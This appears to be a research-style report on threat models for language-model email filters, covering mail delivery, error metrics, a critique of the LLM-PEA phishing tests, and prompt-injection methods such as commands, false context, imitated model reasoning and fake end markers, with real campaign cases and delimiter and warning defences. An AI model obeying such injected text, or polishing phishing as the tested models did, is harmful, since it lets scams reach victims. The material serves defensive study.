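# Threat models for language-model email filters that judge messages by their text

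## How a language-model email filter works and what a threat model specifies

A language-model email filter gives an incoming message to a large language model and uses the model's answer to decide whether to deliver, flag or block the message. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The filter's main targets are phishing and business email compromise. In phishing, an attacker poses as someone the recipient trusts to obtain a password, a payment or a click. In business email compromise, the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for money or information, often without including a link or file.

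Older filters rely mostly on signals other than the wording, such as the reputation of the sending server or lists of known bad links. A language model can also judge what the message asks for. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, a 2026 post by the email security vendor Abnormal, gives the example of a supplier who changes bank details in the middle of an invoice thread. Judging whether a real supplier would do that requires everyday business knowledge, which a model acquires in training. But the attacker writes the message, which is most of what the model judges.

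### From the sending server to the verdict

An email consists of an envelope and a message. The envelope holds the sender and recipient addresses that one mail server gives another during delivery, under RFC 5321, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2008). The message has a header section and an optional body, as specified in the IETF's *Internet Message Format* (2024). The headers include the From and Subject lines that the recipient sees. The sending side writes both the envelope and the message, and the format does not require the From line to match the envelope's sender address.

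The message enters the receiving organisation through a border server, the gateway between the internet and the organisation's own machines, and ends at a delivery server that puts it in a mailbox. Along the way, a server normally runs sender verification, a set of checks outside the message text, chiefly SPF, DKIM and DMARC, on whether a domain authorised the message. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) specifies how that server reports the results in an Authentication-Results header, which it adds at the top of the message for later filters to read. The header often has no protection against forgery, so an attacker could add a favourable one before sending. The receiving organisation therefore has to delete any incoming Authentication-Results header labelled as its own. Kucherawy uses the term "trust boundary" for the line between an organisation's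 own services and everything outside them.

Next the filter has to turn the body into text. MIME, the standard for messages with several parts, lets a sender include an HTML version, a plain-text version and attachments in one message, and the two versions can differ. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, had to choose between them for 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. They used the HTML version where one existed, because mail programs show it rather than the plain text, and discarded elements that the HTML marks as hidden. Theirs was a measurement study, but a working filter has to make the same decisions, which determine whether the model receives what the recipient sees.

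The filter then builds the prompt, the full text sent to the model. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts used in its tests. The shortest gives the model the role of an email security analyst, asks it to classify the email, includes the email, and requires exactly one of two labels, phishing or safe. A longer version lists five things to look for, including an urgent tone, suspicious links and requests for sensitive information. Both prompts put the developer's instructions and the stranger's message in the same text. This makes room for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted context rather than as material to judge.

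Some designs give the model more information. A 2024 white paper from Cisco shows headers, content and the findings of other detectors combined in a single classification prompt. Abnormal supplies the email as a record of extracted fields and asks the model for a probability for each possible answer. With a probability, the operator can set thresholds so that the system removes messages above one value, sends those in a middle band to review, and delivers the rest. A label alone doesn't allow for a middle band, and sometimes the model doesn't return a usable label. Hasan and colleagues excluded answers they could not parse from their analysis, but a filter in use must still decide what to do with the message.

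| What the filter handles | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Envelope addresses, From and Subject lines | Sending side |
| HTML body, plain-text body, attachments | Sending side |
| Authentication-Results header | Receiving server, provided it deletes forged copies |
| Extracted text | Receiving system's code, working on the sender's material |
| Instruction and list of labels | Filter's developer |
| Label or probability | Model, after processing the instruction and the message together |
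| Delivery, review or removal | Receiving system's rules |

### The four entries of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and feedback, and defences are judged against it. Most of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards agency.

The taxonomy sorts attackers' goals by whether they want to break the filter's availability, integrity or privacy. An attacker who gets a malicious message labelled safe violates the filter's integrity, and doing this by shaping the input to a trained model is called evasion. An attacker could also target availability by sending messages that take a lot of computation to process and slow the filter down, or target privacy by extracting the filter's instructions. Evasion matters most for a filter whose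 only output is a verdict.

A threat model specifies how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as which model a vendor uses but not the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst case.

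**Capability.** Anyone who can send an email has testing data control, the taxonomy's term for control over the inputs that a deployed model classifies. An attacker could plausibly also have training data control if the filter learns from messages that users report. To control the model or its source code, an attacker would normally need access to the developer's or a supplier's systems.

Vassilev and colleagues treat **feedback** as a capability called query access, in which the attacker submits inputs and receives labels or confidence scores. A threat model for email should list feedback separately, because an attacker can get it without formal access to the filter. With a test mailbox at the same provider, the attacker can see whether a message landed in the inbox or in spam. TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* describes a phishing kit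 that runs this check in a loop and has a language model revise the message after each failure. The security company Varonis analysed the kit, which has been on sale since March 2026.

The taxonomy has separate parts for predictive and generative AI. A language-model filter falls under both because it is a generative model used as a classifier. The predictive part covers evasion and the generative part covers prompt injection, so a threat model that uses only one part will be incomplete.

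### Text-only delivery

In text-only delivery, the attacker can act on the filter only through the text of a message. Hasan and colleagues describe this most clearly. Their attacker wants the model to label phishing as safe or to do something unsafe, such as polishing a phishing text. The attacker can write anything in the email, including rearranged sentences, embedded instructions, false context, a claim of authority or text in another language. Hasan and colleagues rule out attachment exploits, network-level attacks and compromised accounts (genuine mailboxes that an attacker controls and can send from).

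Their remaining assumptions are that the filter runs on fixed instructions, that it has no outside verification of who sent the message, and that its designer does not know in advance which manipulation to expect. The lack of verification makes the attacker stronger, because the filter cannot check a false name in the text against any outside source.

Hasan and colleagues do not specify what the attacker knows about the filter or whether the attacker learns the verdict. In their experiments, the injected texts contain the filter's exact label for harmless mail, so the attacker in those tests already knows something about the prompt. A designer who reuses the threat model should specify both missing details, because a filter can do well against an attacker who guesses the labels and badly against one who has seen them.

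A threat model that assumes text-only delivery fits most of the 2.9 million phishing emails that Park and colleagues studied, all of which people had noticed and reported. About 87% had no attachment, and the most common request by far, in 73% of the whole collection, was to follow a link. The model is a poor fit for the other 13%, which carried an image, a PDF or a calendar invitation. PDFs tended to replace the message text, and the emails that carried them had much shorter bodies. Nearly two thirds of the PDFs were invoices in a private company's name that directed the victim to make contact offline, for example by telephone. These invoices rely on persuasive text rather than a software exploit, but a filter that extracts only the email body will miss that text.

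### When a defensive assumption holds

A defensive assumption is a claim about the attacker or the system that must be true for a defence to work. The same claim can be true under one threat model and false under another. Suppose a filter treats mail more leniently when sender verification shows that it came from a supplier's real domain. This defence assumes that an attacker can't send mail from that domain. The assumption holds for a stranger who forges the supplier's address, because the forged message fails the check. It is false for an attacker who has taken over a mailbox at the supplier, whose messages pass the check and are treated leniently.

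A designer may also assume that attackers don't know which phrasings get through the filter. This is reasonable if each attacker sends one message and gets no feedback, but not if attackers can send drafts to a test mailbox until one arrives. An experiment that submits each malicious message once provides evidence about attackers without feedback, but very little about attackers with a test mailbox, however many messages it includes.

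### Counting the errors

Four measures recur in the research. Recall is the share of malicious messages that the filter labels malicious. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it labels malicious. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are malicious. The attack success rate is the share of malicious messages altered to evade the filter that it labels safe.

Precision depends on how rare malicious mail is, and recall and the false positive rate do not reveal this by themselves. Take 100,000 messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. There are 100 malicious messages, and the filter catches 95. There are 99,900 legitimate ones, and it flags 999. Of the 1,094 flagged messages, then, 95 are malicious, a precision of just under 9%. In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and malicious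 share $p$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With the same recall and the same mail, a precision of 99% would require a false positive rate of roughly one in 100,000.

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real mail does, which inflates precision. Hasan and colleagues ran one test on 170 legitimate English emails and 9 phishing emails, so about 5% were malicious. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, caught 8 of the 9 and wrongly flagged 4 legitimate messages, for a precision of 67%. With 1 malicious message in 1,000, the same error rates would give a precision below 4%. Nine phishing emails are also too few to estimate recall reliably. Abnormal's benchmark has the same problem with precision, as the company acknowledges. It compares models by how many attacks they catch at 99% precision, but computes precision as if half of all mail were attacks.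 At the same error rates, precision would fall to 9% on mail with 1 attack in 1,000.

The attack success rate needs to be compared with the model's results on the same messages without the attack. Hasan and colleagues added one injected instruction to 1,000 phishing emails, and Grok-3, another 2025 model, labelled 12.3% of them safe. But before any attack, Grok-3 had already misjudged 12% of the balanced test set from which those emails came, counting misses and false alarms together. These figures therefore don't show whether the injection had a large effect or almost none. Their rewording test is better designed because it started with phishing emails that all three of their models had already caught, so a safe label afterwards suggests that the rewording caused the change.

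### Where such filters run

Large providers already use language models to filter live mail, though the performance figures here come from the companies themselves. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* (Cohen, 2025) reports that a Microsoft model in service since April 2025 blocks a million phishing emails a day with an accuracy above 99.99%. Cohen gives no false positive rate and does not define accuracy. In the worked example above, a filter that labelled every message safe would be 99.9% accurate and catch nothing. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024), a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam lets Gmail block 20% more spam than before.

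Email filters rarely rely on a language model alone. Microsoft's documentation describes large and small language models used alongside other machine learning. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, language models tag unwanted mail by type, and engineers use the tags to train a smaller model to detect one class of phishing, fake sales offers. According to Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026), the smaller model produces a risk score, which the system weighs with sender reputation, link behaviour and past context before it blocks, quarantines or allows a message. In that design, an attacker who fools the language model causes a wrong tag and perhaps corrupts some training data, but still has to get past the risk score.

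Cost is another reason to use a large language model on only some messages. Abnormal says its current detection costs about a cent per thousand emails, while the most expensive language model it tested costs $52 per thousand. It expects to run cheap models on every message and large language models only on the few that need them. Filtering with cheap models first also raises the share of malicious messages among those that reach the language model. If that share is 1 in 10, the filter in the worked example has a precision of 91%, assuming that its error rates stay the same on these harder messages, which is doubtful.

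Microsoft says that 90% of the emails users report as suspicious are harmless and that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to clear each one, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025). Microsoft sells a language-model agent that sorts these reports without step-by-step direction. *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025) announced the agent's general release that November. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the report malicious, but closes the alert itself if it judges the report a false alarm. A phishing email that fools the agent therefore also causes it to close the alert raised by the employee who spotted the email.

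## The attacker who can only write text

The threat model in which an attacker can only deliver text comes from LLM-PEA, a framework that Hasan and colleagues built in 2025 to test language-model filters against phishing. Each of the threat model's assumptions can fail in a particular way.

| Assumption | When it stops being true |
|---|---|
| The attacker can write any text in the email | Hardly ever, since anyone who can send mail can do this |
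| The filter runs on fixed instructions | The operator edits the prompt |
| The filter has no outside check on who sent the message | The filter receives the results of sender verification |
| The attacker controls no genuine account | The attacker takes over a mailbox |
| The attacker uses no attachment exploits or network attacks | The message carries a malicious file, or the attacker tampers with mail in transit |
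| The defender does not know the technique in advance | The operator has tuned the filter to a known attack |

This threat model excludes stolen accounts, attachment exploits and network attacks, which makes the defender's task easier. A filter that does well under it may still fail against an attacker who uses a stolen account.

Judging text alone also causes more false alarms. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, had Gemini-3.1-Pro classify 23,100 emails, first from the subject and body only and then with the sender's address, links and attachment names added. Legitimate emails flagged as phishing fell from 398 to 215, and phishing emails labelled valid fell from 33 to 13. These results probably overstate the value of the extra fields, because a language model invented many of them under a rule that phishing emails had to use lookalike or made-up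 domains while legitimate ones could use real company domains.

### What the experiment covered

Hasan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and the 2024 model GPT-4o. They made five test sets from a public email dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. In that dataset, 61% of messages are legitimate and 39% are phishing.

| Test set | Legitimate | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
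| Imbalanced | 180 | 20 |
| Reworded | 0 | 189 |
| Injected | 0 | 1,134 (six versions of each reworded email) |
| Translated, per language | 170 | 9 |

They also ran a separate injection test on the 1,000 phishing emails of the balanced set.

The threat model lists eight kinds of manipulation, and the tests cover only part of that range. For example, an attacker in the threat model can exploit authority by impersonating a person or institution the recipient trusts. The matching test line instead addresses the model in the name of its administrator. The threat model also includes urgent emotional appeals, but the matching test line only asserts complete certainty that the email is legitimate. All six injected lines contain the filter's own label for safe mail. The results therefore concern one family of prompt injections and don't show how the models would handle, say, a better impersonation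 of the recipient's manager.

Deliberate character substitution, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, also went untested. Hasan and colleagues found five emails with unusual characters, but the characters were left over from old mail systems. The models classified these emails correctly in 42 of 45 attempts.

### Accuracy before any attack

On the balanced set, GPT-4o classified 95% of emails correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. In 2,000 emails, that is about 100, 120 and 240 errors respectively, counting both misses and false alarms.

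Hasan and colleagues obtained these figures with the prompt that lists five warning signs. On the imbalanced set, Grok-3 caught 97.5% of the phishing with that prompt (recall), but only 34.3% of the messages it flagged were phishing (precision). With the shortest prompt, recall was 65% and precision was 71.4%. Litvak's *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports failure rates above 97% for email agents under valid prompts that the experimenter had optimised to make them fail. Few operators would end up with such a prompt by accident, but the assumption of fixed instructions covers filters of very different quality.

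Some of the reported figures, such as a recall of 97.5%, can't come from a single pass through 20 phishing emails, which could give 95% or 100% but nothing in between. An average over two runs would fit, although Hasan and colleagues describe the evaluations as single-pass. Repeated runs can differ. Bartell (2026), in *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, gave three public chatbots the same 2,000 emails in six runs and found ChatGPT's scores and categories highly inconsistent.

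The labels may be wrong too. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) audited what appears to be the same Kaggle dataset with a small model they had trained for the task. The model's confident predictions contradicted 4,038 of 18,634 labels, or 22%. Bobe and colleagues describe these cases as messages labeled legitimate that the model classified as spam, and warn that people still need to check them because the model also makes mistakes. If many of those labels are wrong, some of the false alarms in the LLM-PEA tests were not errors.

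High accuracy on this dataset does not carry over to other phishing. For *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?*, Zhou (2025) had a language model write 1,000 phishing emails aimed at invented academics, without fixed templates. GPT-4o missed 99.8% of them and Grok 3 missed 48.8%. On a second set, which followed four attack templates, GPT-4o missed 70.3% and Grok 3 missed 6.4%. Zhou's sets contain no legitimate mail and the prompts differ from those in LLM-PEA, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap this large means an operator can't assume 95% accuracy on the organisation's own mail.

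### Rewording

Hasan and colleagues tested rewording on 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all caught. They had GPT-4o rewrite each email in professional business language while keeping its meaning and its requests. After they discarded refusals and corrupted texts, 189 rewritten emails remained. GPT-4o missed 8 of them (4.2%), Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 (12.7%) and Grok-3 missed none.

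When Hasan and colleagues retested the original emails, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.5% accuracy, which corresponds to one miss in 189. One changed verdict is far too few to explain the 24 misses. Those 24 misses give a miss rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 18%. The selection left out phishing emails that were already harder to catch, and the miss rate might be higher on those.

Grok-3's perfect result is less impressive than it looks because Grok-3 also flags more legitimate mail. Its precision and recall on the imbalanced set, with the five-sign prompt, imply that it flagged about 21% of legitimate emails, compared with 7% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Across the three models, the more legitimate emails a model flagged, the fewer reworded phishing emails it missed, as would happen if some models simply flag more mail of every kind. The reworded set contained no legitimate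 mail, so the test could not measure false alarms.

The test also provides some evidence on the attacker's other goal in the threat model, getting a language model to polish a phishing text. GPT-4o polished at least 189 of the 200 emails it received.

### Injected instructions

In the first injection test, Hasan and colleagues added one line to each of the 1,000 phishing emails in the balanced set, telling the model that its task was now to label every email safe. GPT-4o labelled 4.2% of the emails safe, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 1.3% and Grok-3 labelled 12.3%.

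These rates lack a baseline on the same emails without the line, but the paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of it. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the balanced set and $f$ its false positive rate on the imbalanced set. Then

$$\text{misses without injection} \approx 2000\,(1-a) - 1000\,f$$

The first term is the total number of errors, and the second is the expected number of false alarms. The table gives approximate 95% ranges that allow for the small sample of 180 legitimate emails used to estimate $f$.

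| Model | Total errors | Estimated false alarms | Estimated misses without injection | Misses with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 69 | 31 (0 to 59) | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 120 | 51 | 69 (26 to 93) | 13 |
| Grok-3 | 240 | 208 | 32 (0 to 85) | 123 |

On this estimate, the injected line helped the attacker against Grok-3, made no clear difference with GPT-4o, and backfired with Claude Sonnet 4. But the estimate holds only if the injection test used the five-sign prompt, and Hasan and colleagues do not say which prompt they used. With the shortest prompt, Grok-3 missed 35% of the phishing emails in the imbalanced set, and 12.3% would be an improvement on that. So none of the three percentages can safely be treated as the effect of the injection.

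The second test used six injected lines. One was the same change of task. The other five each claimed one thing: that the email belonged to a legitimate transaction, that an administrator had ordered a safe label, that the email was certainly legitimate, that earlier warning signs were mistaken, or that security systems had verified the source. Hasan and colleagues added each line to each of the 189 reworded emails, making 1,134 test cases. GPT-4o missed 13 (1.1%), Claude Sonnet 4 missed 33 (2.9%) and Grok-3 missed 18 (1.6%).

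Without an injected line, the same reworded emails had produced 8, 24 and 0 misses, which serve as a baseline. If the lines had made no difference, six copies of each email would have produced 48, 144 and 0 misses. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore caught at least 111 copies of emails that it had missed without the line. Most likely, a line telling the filter how to classify an email looks suspicious in itself, which cancels the effect of the rewording. Variation between runs may account for part of the drop in misses. Grok-3's misses, however, rose from 0 to 18, so the lines probably did work on some emails.

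Against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the attacker did better with rewording alone than with the combined attack. Hasan and colleagues argue that combined attacks expose weaknesses that tests of single attacks miss, but their only test of a combination gives this argument little support.

The pooled rates may also understate the threat because an attacker can send all six versions of an email and needs only one to arrive. Hasan and colleagues do not break the results down by email or by template, so Claude Sonnet 4's 33 misses could involve between 6 and 33 of the original emails. An attacker who sent all six versions would therefore have succeeded with between 3% and 17% of the emails.

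All three models in the paper have a precision of 1.00 in the injection tests, but those test sets contain only phishing, so no flag could be wrong. The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10–40%, but the highest of the nine rates in its tables is 12.7%, and seven are below 5%. The figures closest to 40% are Grok-3's false positive rates on translated mail, which measure how often it flagged legitimate messages.

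### Translation

An attacker might write in a language the model handles less well. To test this, Hasan and colleagues translated a sample of English emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

| Language | GPT-4o false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4 false alarms | Grok-3 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 (10.0%) | 4 (2.4%) | 41 (24.1%) |
| Bangla | 22 (12.9%) | 52 (30.6%) | 75 (44.1%) |
| Chinese | 24 (14.1%) | 29 (17.1%) | 76 (44.7%) |
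| Hindi | 24 (14.1%) | 42 (24.7%) | 70 (41.2%) |

Translating phishing emails did not help them evade the filter in this test, as no model missed more of them in another language than in English. GPT-4o caught 8 of the 9 phishing emails in each of English, Bangla and Chinese, and all 9 in Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 8 in English and all 9 in each of the other languages, and Grok-3 caught all 9 in every language. But with only 9 emails, a filter that catches all of them could still have a true miss rate of up to about 28%.

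The evidence on false alarms is stronger, since it comes from 170 emails per language. Claude Sonnet 4 had the fewest false alarms in English but 13 times as many in Bangla, so it lost its advantage. GPT-4o's count changed by only five to seven emails. False alarms on the scale of Claude's could also help attackers indirectly, because an operator who relaxes the filter to let legitimate Bangla mail through gives attackers a reason to write in Bangla.

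These results may not hold for mail that people write in these languages, because the legitimate emails were translations from English. Two of the three LLM-PEA prompts include an instruction to treat grammatical errors as a warning sign, so the model could mistake a clumsily translated legitimate email for an attack. A designer with Bangla-speaking users would need to test on those users' real mail.

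The language of the filter's instructions can also affect how many attacks it catches. When Zhou kept the phishing emails in English but wrote the prompt in Chinese, the share caught fell modestly, from 99.0% to 97.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 51.2% to 46.5% for Grok 3 and from 28.5% to 24.6% for GPT-5.

The language a text is written in seems to have caused misses more directly in older and smaller detectors. *PhishLang* (2024) describes a phishing-website detector built on a small language model. Of the 261 phishing sites the detector missed, 118 were in Japanese, Spanish, German or Italian.

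### What fixed templates can establish

Hasan and colleagues used a static attack, meaning that they injected the same lines against every model and did not revise them after a failure. When a static attack succeeds, it proves that the weakness exists in that model with that prompt. A low success rate is much weaker evidence of security, because it applies only to the lines tested, and another attacker may write better ones.

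*RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection for AI agents, claims robustness only against static attacks. Its developers also tried a program that optimises injections against a particular model, but the program found nothing to improve on, and they did not count that failure as evidence of robustness. Their caution seems right given *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which agent defences with low attack success rates on static tests had rates of up to 50% once the attacks could adapt.

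Old phishing emails have the same limitation as fixed templates. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six newer models as email agents. All six safely handled every phishing email from public collections, but four did much worse on messages that a program had adapted using the models' own responses.

Fixed templates are still useful for comparing versions of one filter, because an operator can run the same set after every change to the prompt or the model. The set should include each phishing email with and without the injected line, and legitimate emails with the line added, so the operator can tell whether the filter reacts to the line or to the rest of the message. Running each email several times would show how much verdicts vary by chance, and separate results for each template would show which one an attacker would choose.

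### The tested models and their replacements

Two of the three models are no longer available from their developers. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Grok-3 retired on 15 May 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o for developers on 14 January 2027. The LLM-PEA percentages are therefore a record of models from 2024 and 2025 and shouldn't serve as estimates for a filter built now.

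The attack can still work against newer models. In *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), text injected into phishing web pages got past GPT-5 in 39.9% of cases when the prompt was minimal.

The assumption of fixed instructions also doesn't cover changes to the model, as the retirement of Grok-3 shows. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, requests for Grok-3 now go automatically to Grok 4.3, and developers don't need to change their code. A filter built on Grok-3 may still have the same prompt, but a different model now produces its verdicts, so the operator's earlier test results no longer apply.

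## Instructions to the filter inside the message

In a prompt injection against a filter, the attacker adds text to a message to change the label that the model gives it. The attacker needs only a wrong label, which is already one of the labels the filter's developer allows, whereas an attacker who targets an AI assistant usually wants an action, such as forwarding a file. The lines that Hasan and colleagues injected were crude. Other researchers have used subtler text against newer models, and some attackers have tried it in real mail.

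### How a message can change its own label

A typical filter's code pastes each message into a gap in a prompt template. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) describes this way of building prompts as common but fragile. The software then converts the whole prompt, including the developer's question and the stranger's message, into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model processes as numbers. Special tokens can mark where the developer's text ends and other text begins, but they are part of the same sequence, and they work as boundaries only to the extent that the model has learned in training to treat them that way.

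The model then processes the sequence, and any token can affect how it interprets later ones. No step separates commands from the material to judge. Database software once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent way to guarantee that they won't follow commands in an email.

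Finally, the model gives each possible next token a score. If the filter answers with one of two labels, the verdict depends on the difference between two scores:

$$F = z_{\text{phishing}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

The filter flags the message if $F$ is above zero. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) uses the same formula for judges, which are language models that grade other text, when the judge answers yes or no. An injection succeeds if it pushes $F$ below zero, and it doesn't have to look like a command to do that. In the paper's tests, the open model Qwen3-30B accepted a single everyday word in place of a wrong answer between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the test set.

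Those figures overstate the danger to an email filter, because the word replaced the whole answer. When Li, Wu and Liu instead appended their strings to a wrong answer, the average success rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges but reached 58% for a specialised judge. Phishing is more like the second case, because the attacker has to keep the request that makes the message phishing.

The style of the injected text matters too. Ye and colleagues, cited by Gros and Gleave, studied how models internally represent who is speaking. When they put text in a user's style inside the markers for a tool's output, the models still represented it mostly as a user's text. An attacker can't send a message from the developer's position in the prompt, but can imitate how a developer writes.

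### Commands, false context and imitation

The most familiar injection is a command to return a particular label or abandon the task. It is also the easiest to recognise, and current systems often resist it. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacks on eight text-screening systems, including GPT-6 Astra. When the task was to block harmful requests, telling a system to ignore its question never made it allow a request it had otherwise blocked.

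False context gives the model a reason to choose the safe label. The text might present the message as part of a security course, or report that another scanner has cleared it, and may contain no instruction. *Clouding the Mirror* tested injections in phishing web pages and found that false context was consistently the strongest technique. With a minimal prompt, it succeeded in 58.3% of cases against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast, both models from 2025. A claim of authority works similarly but seems weaker by itself. Li and colleagues found that forged data misled one system, Jev, when it included a verdict on the content, but not when it included only a claim of authority.

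An attacker can also imitate text that the model or its surrounding software would produce. The injection may be in the first person, as if the model had already started its analysis, or look like metadata from a browser or mail server. It may include a fake marker for the end of the message, so that whatever follows appears to come from the developer. Because a language model works by continuing text, the attacker hopes it will continue from a conclusion the attacker wrote.

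Real injections often mix these types. Some are instead meant to provoke a refusal, a malformed answer or endless reasoning, so that the filter returns no usable verdict.

### Injections in recorded phishing campaigns

In August 2025 a researcher named Anurag analysed a Gmail-themed phishing email about an expiring password, which was covered in Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the email's plain-text part, which most recipients would never see, contained prompt-style instructions for an AI system to reason in long loops and from many perspectives. These would mainly have slowed down the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious mail. Anurag was not certain that the attacker intended a prompt injection and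 thought the text might be noise or a false flag. In IEEE Spectrum, Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint describes other attacks that put an injection in the plain-text part and an unrelated HTML version in front of the recipient.

A fake Booking.com invoice emailed on 6 September 2025 contained hidden text instructing language models to classify it as benign. The hidden text also included a ready-made assessment of the email as a routine, low-risk invoice, so it combined a command with false context. The security company StrongestLayer analysed the email, and SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* summarises the findings. The attack didn't rely on text alone, because the email also had an attachment that exploited a Windows flaw from 2022. SC Media describes the injections as a way of bypassing AI scanners but doesn't name a scanner that let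 the email through.

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign of emails that led to a page for stealing passwords. Scholten and Filar work for the email security company Sublime Security, which published their analysis in June. Beneath the lure and a long blank space, the attacker had placed fake data about the recipient's open browser tabs, followed by first-person sentences written as though an AI system were explaining how it used the data and saying that it ignored embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar interpret this as an attempt to make the model adopt the text as its own reasoning. They also suggest that the fake data could have served as a tracking marker for the phishing kit. Sublime's filter flagged the emails.

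Such cases appear to be rare. In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime, said that headline-making injections were less than 1% of what they see, but didn't specify whether they meant 1% of injections or of all attacks. Attackers much more often pad a message with hidden harmless text, such as a real newsletter, that contains no instruction. Some attackers still use overt injection, though. Sublime Security's *Attack spotlight* lists a 26 October 2026 report on an invoice fraud campaign with injections aimed at email agents.

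These accounts come from security vendors and an individual analyst, and none shows an injection getting a message past a filter. This is only weak evidence that injections fail, because vendors and analysts can describe only the messages they notice. A successful injection would leave a phishing email in an inbox, labeled as safe, and an analyst would probably never see it unless the recipient reported it.

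### Delimiters and warnings

The simplest defence is to put markers around the message and instruct the model to treat everything between them as untrusted. This assumes that the attacker can't forge the closing marker and that the model follows the instruction. Using a new random marker for each message prevents forgery, but whether the model follows the instruction depends on its training.

*Clouding the Mirror* tested a defence called InjectDefuser, which combines random markers, warnings, a list of brands' real domains and a check on the answer's format. The tests used 2,000 versions of fake login pages that all four models had flagged before the researchers added the injections. The researchers counted refusals and malformed answers as successful attacks, and measured false positives separately on 250 legitimate websites.

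| Model | Attack success, minimal prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, InjectDefuser | False positives, minimal prompt | False positives, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

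The defence almost eliminated the attack against GPT-5 without adding false alarms. With Gemma 3, more than a third of attacks still succeeded, and the defence caused the model to flag a quarter of legitimate sites. The list of real domains probably accounts for part of the improvement, but its effect can't be separated from that of the markers and warnings using the table. On real phishing sites with injected text, 8.9% of attacks against GPT-5 still got past the defence, while the other three models did no worse than on the controlled pages.

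Gros and Gleave tested warnings separately, on judges that compared a candidate's answer to a maths problem with the correct answer. For each prompt layout, they had another language model write an attack and revise it over seven rounds based on how often it worked. They then tried the best attacks on new problems. The table shows how often judges accepted an attack that contained no solution.

| Model | Instructions in system message | Same, with warning | Answer in tool output | Answer in tool output, with warnings |
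|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |

A warning nearly stopped the attacks on GPT-5.4 when the answer stayed in the user's part of the prompt, but it made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. Across seven models and three grading tasks, Gros and Gleave made 42 comparisons between attacks with a warning and attacks without one. The warning clearly helped in 7 and clearly hurt in 3. A designer therefore can't assume a warning that works with one model will work with its replacement.

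The attacker could rewrite the text after seeing the results, which made the task unusually difficult for these judges. But the attacker also needed a single text that worked on every problem, so in that respect the attack was harder than in email.

### Models trained to rank instructions

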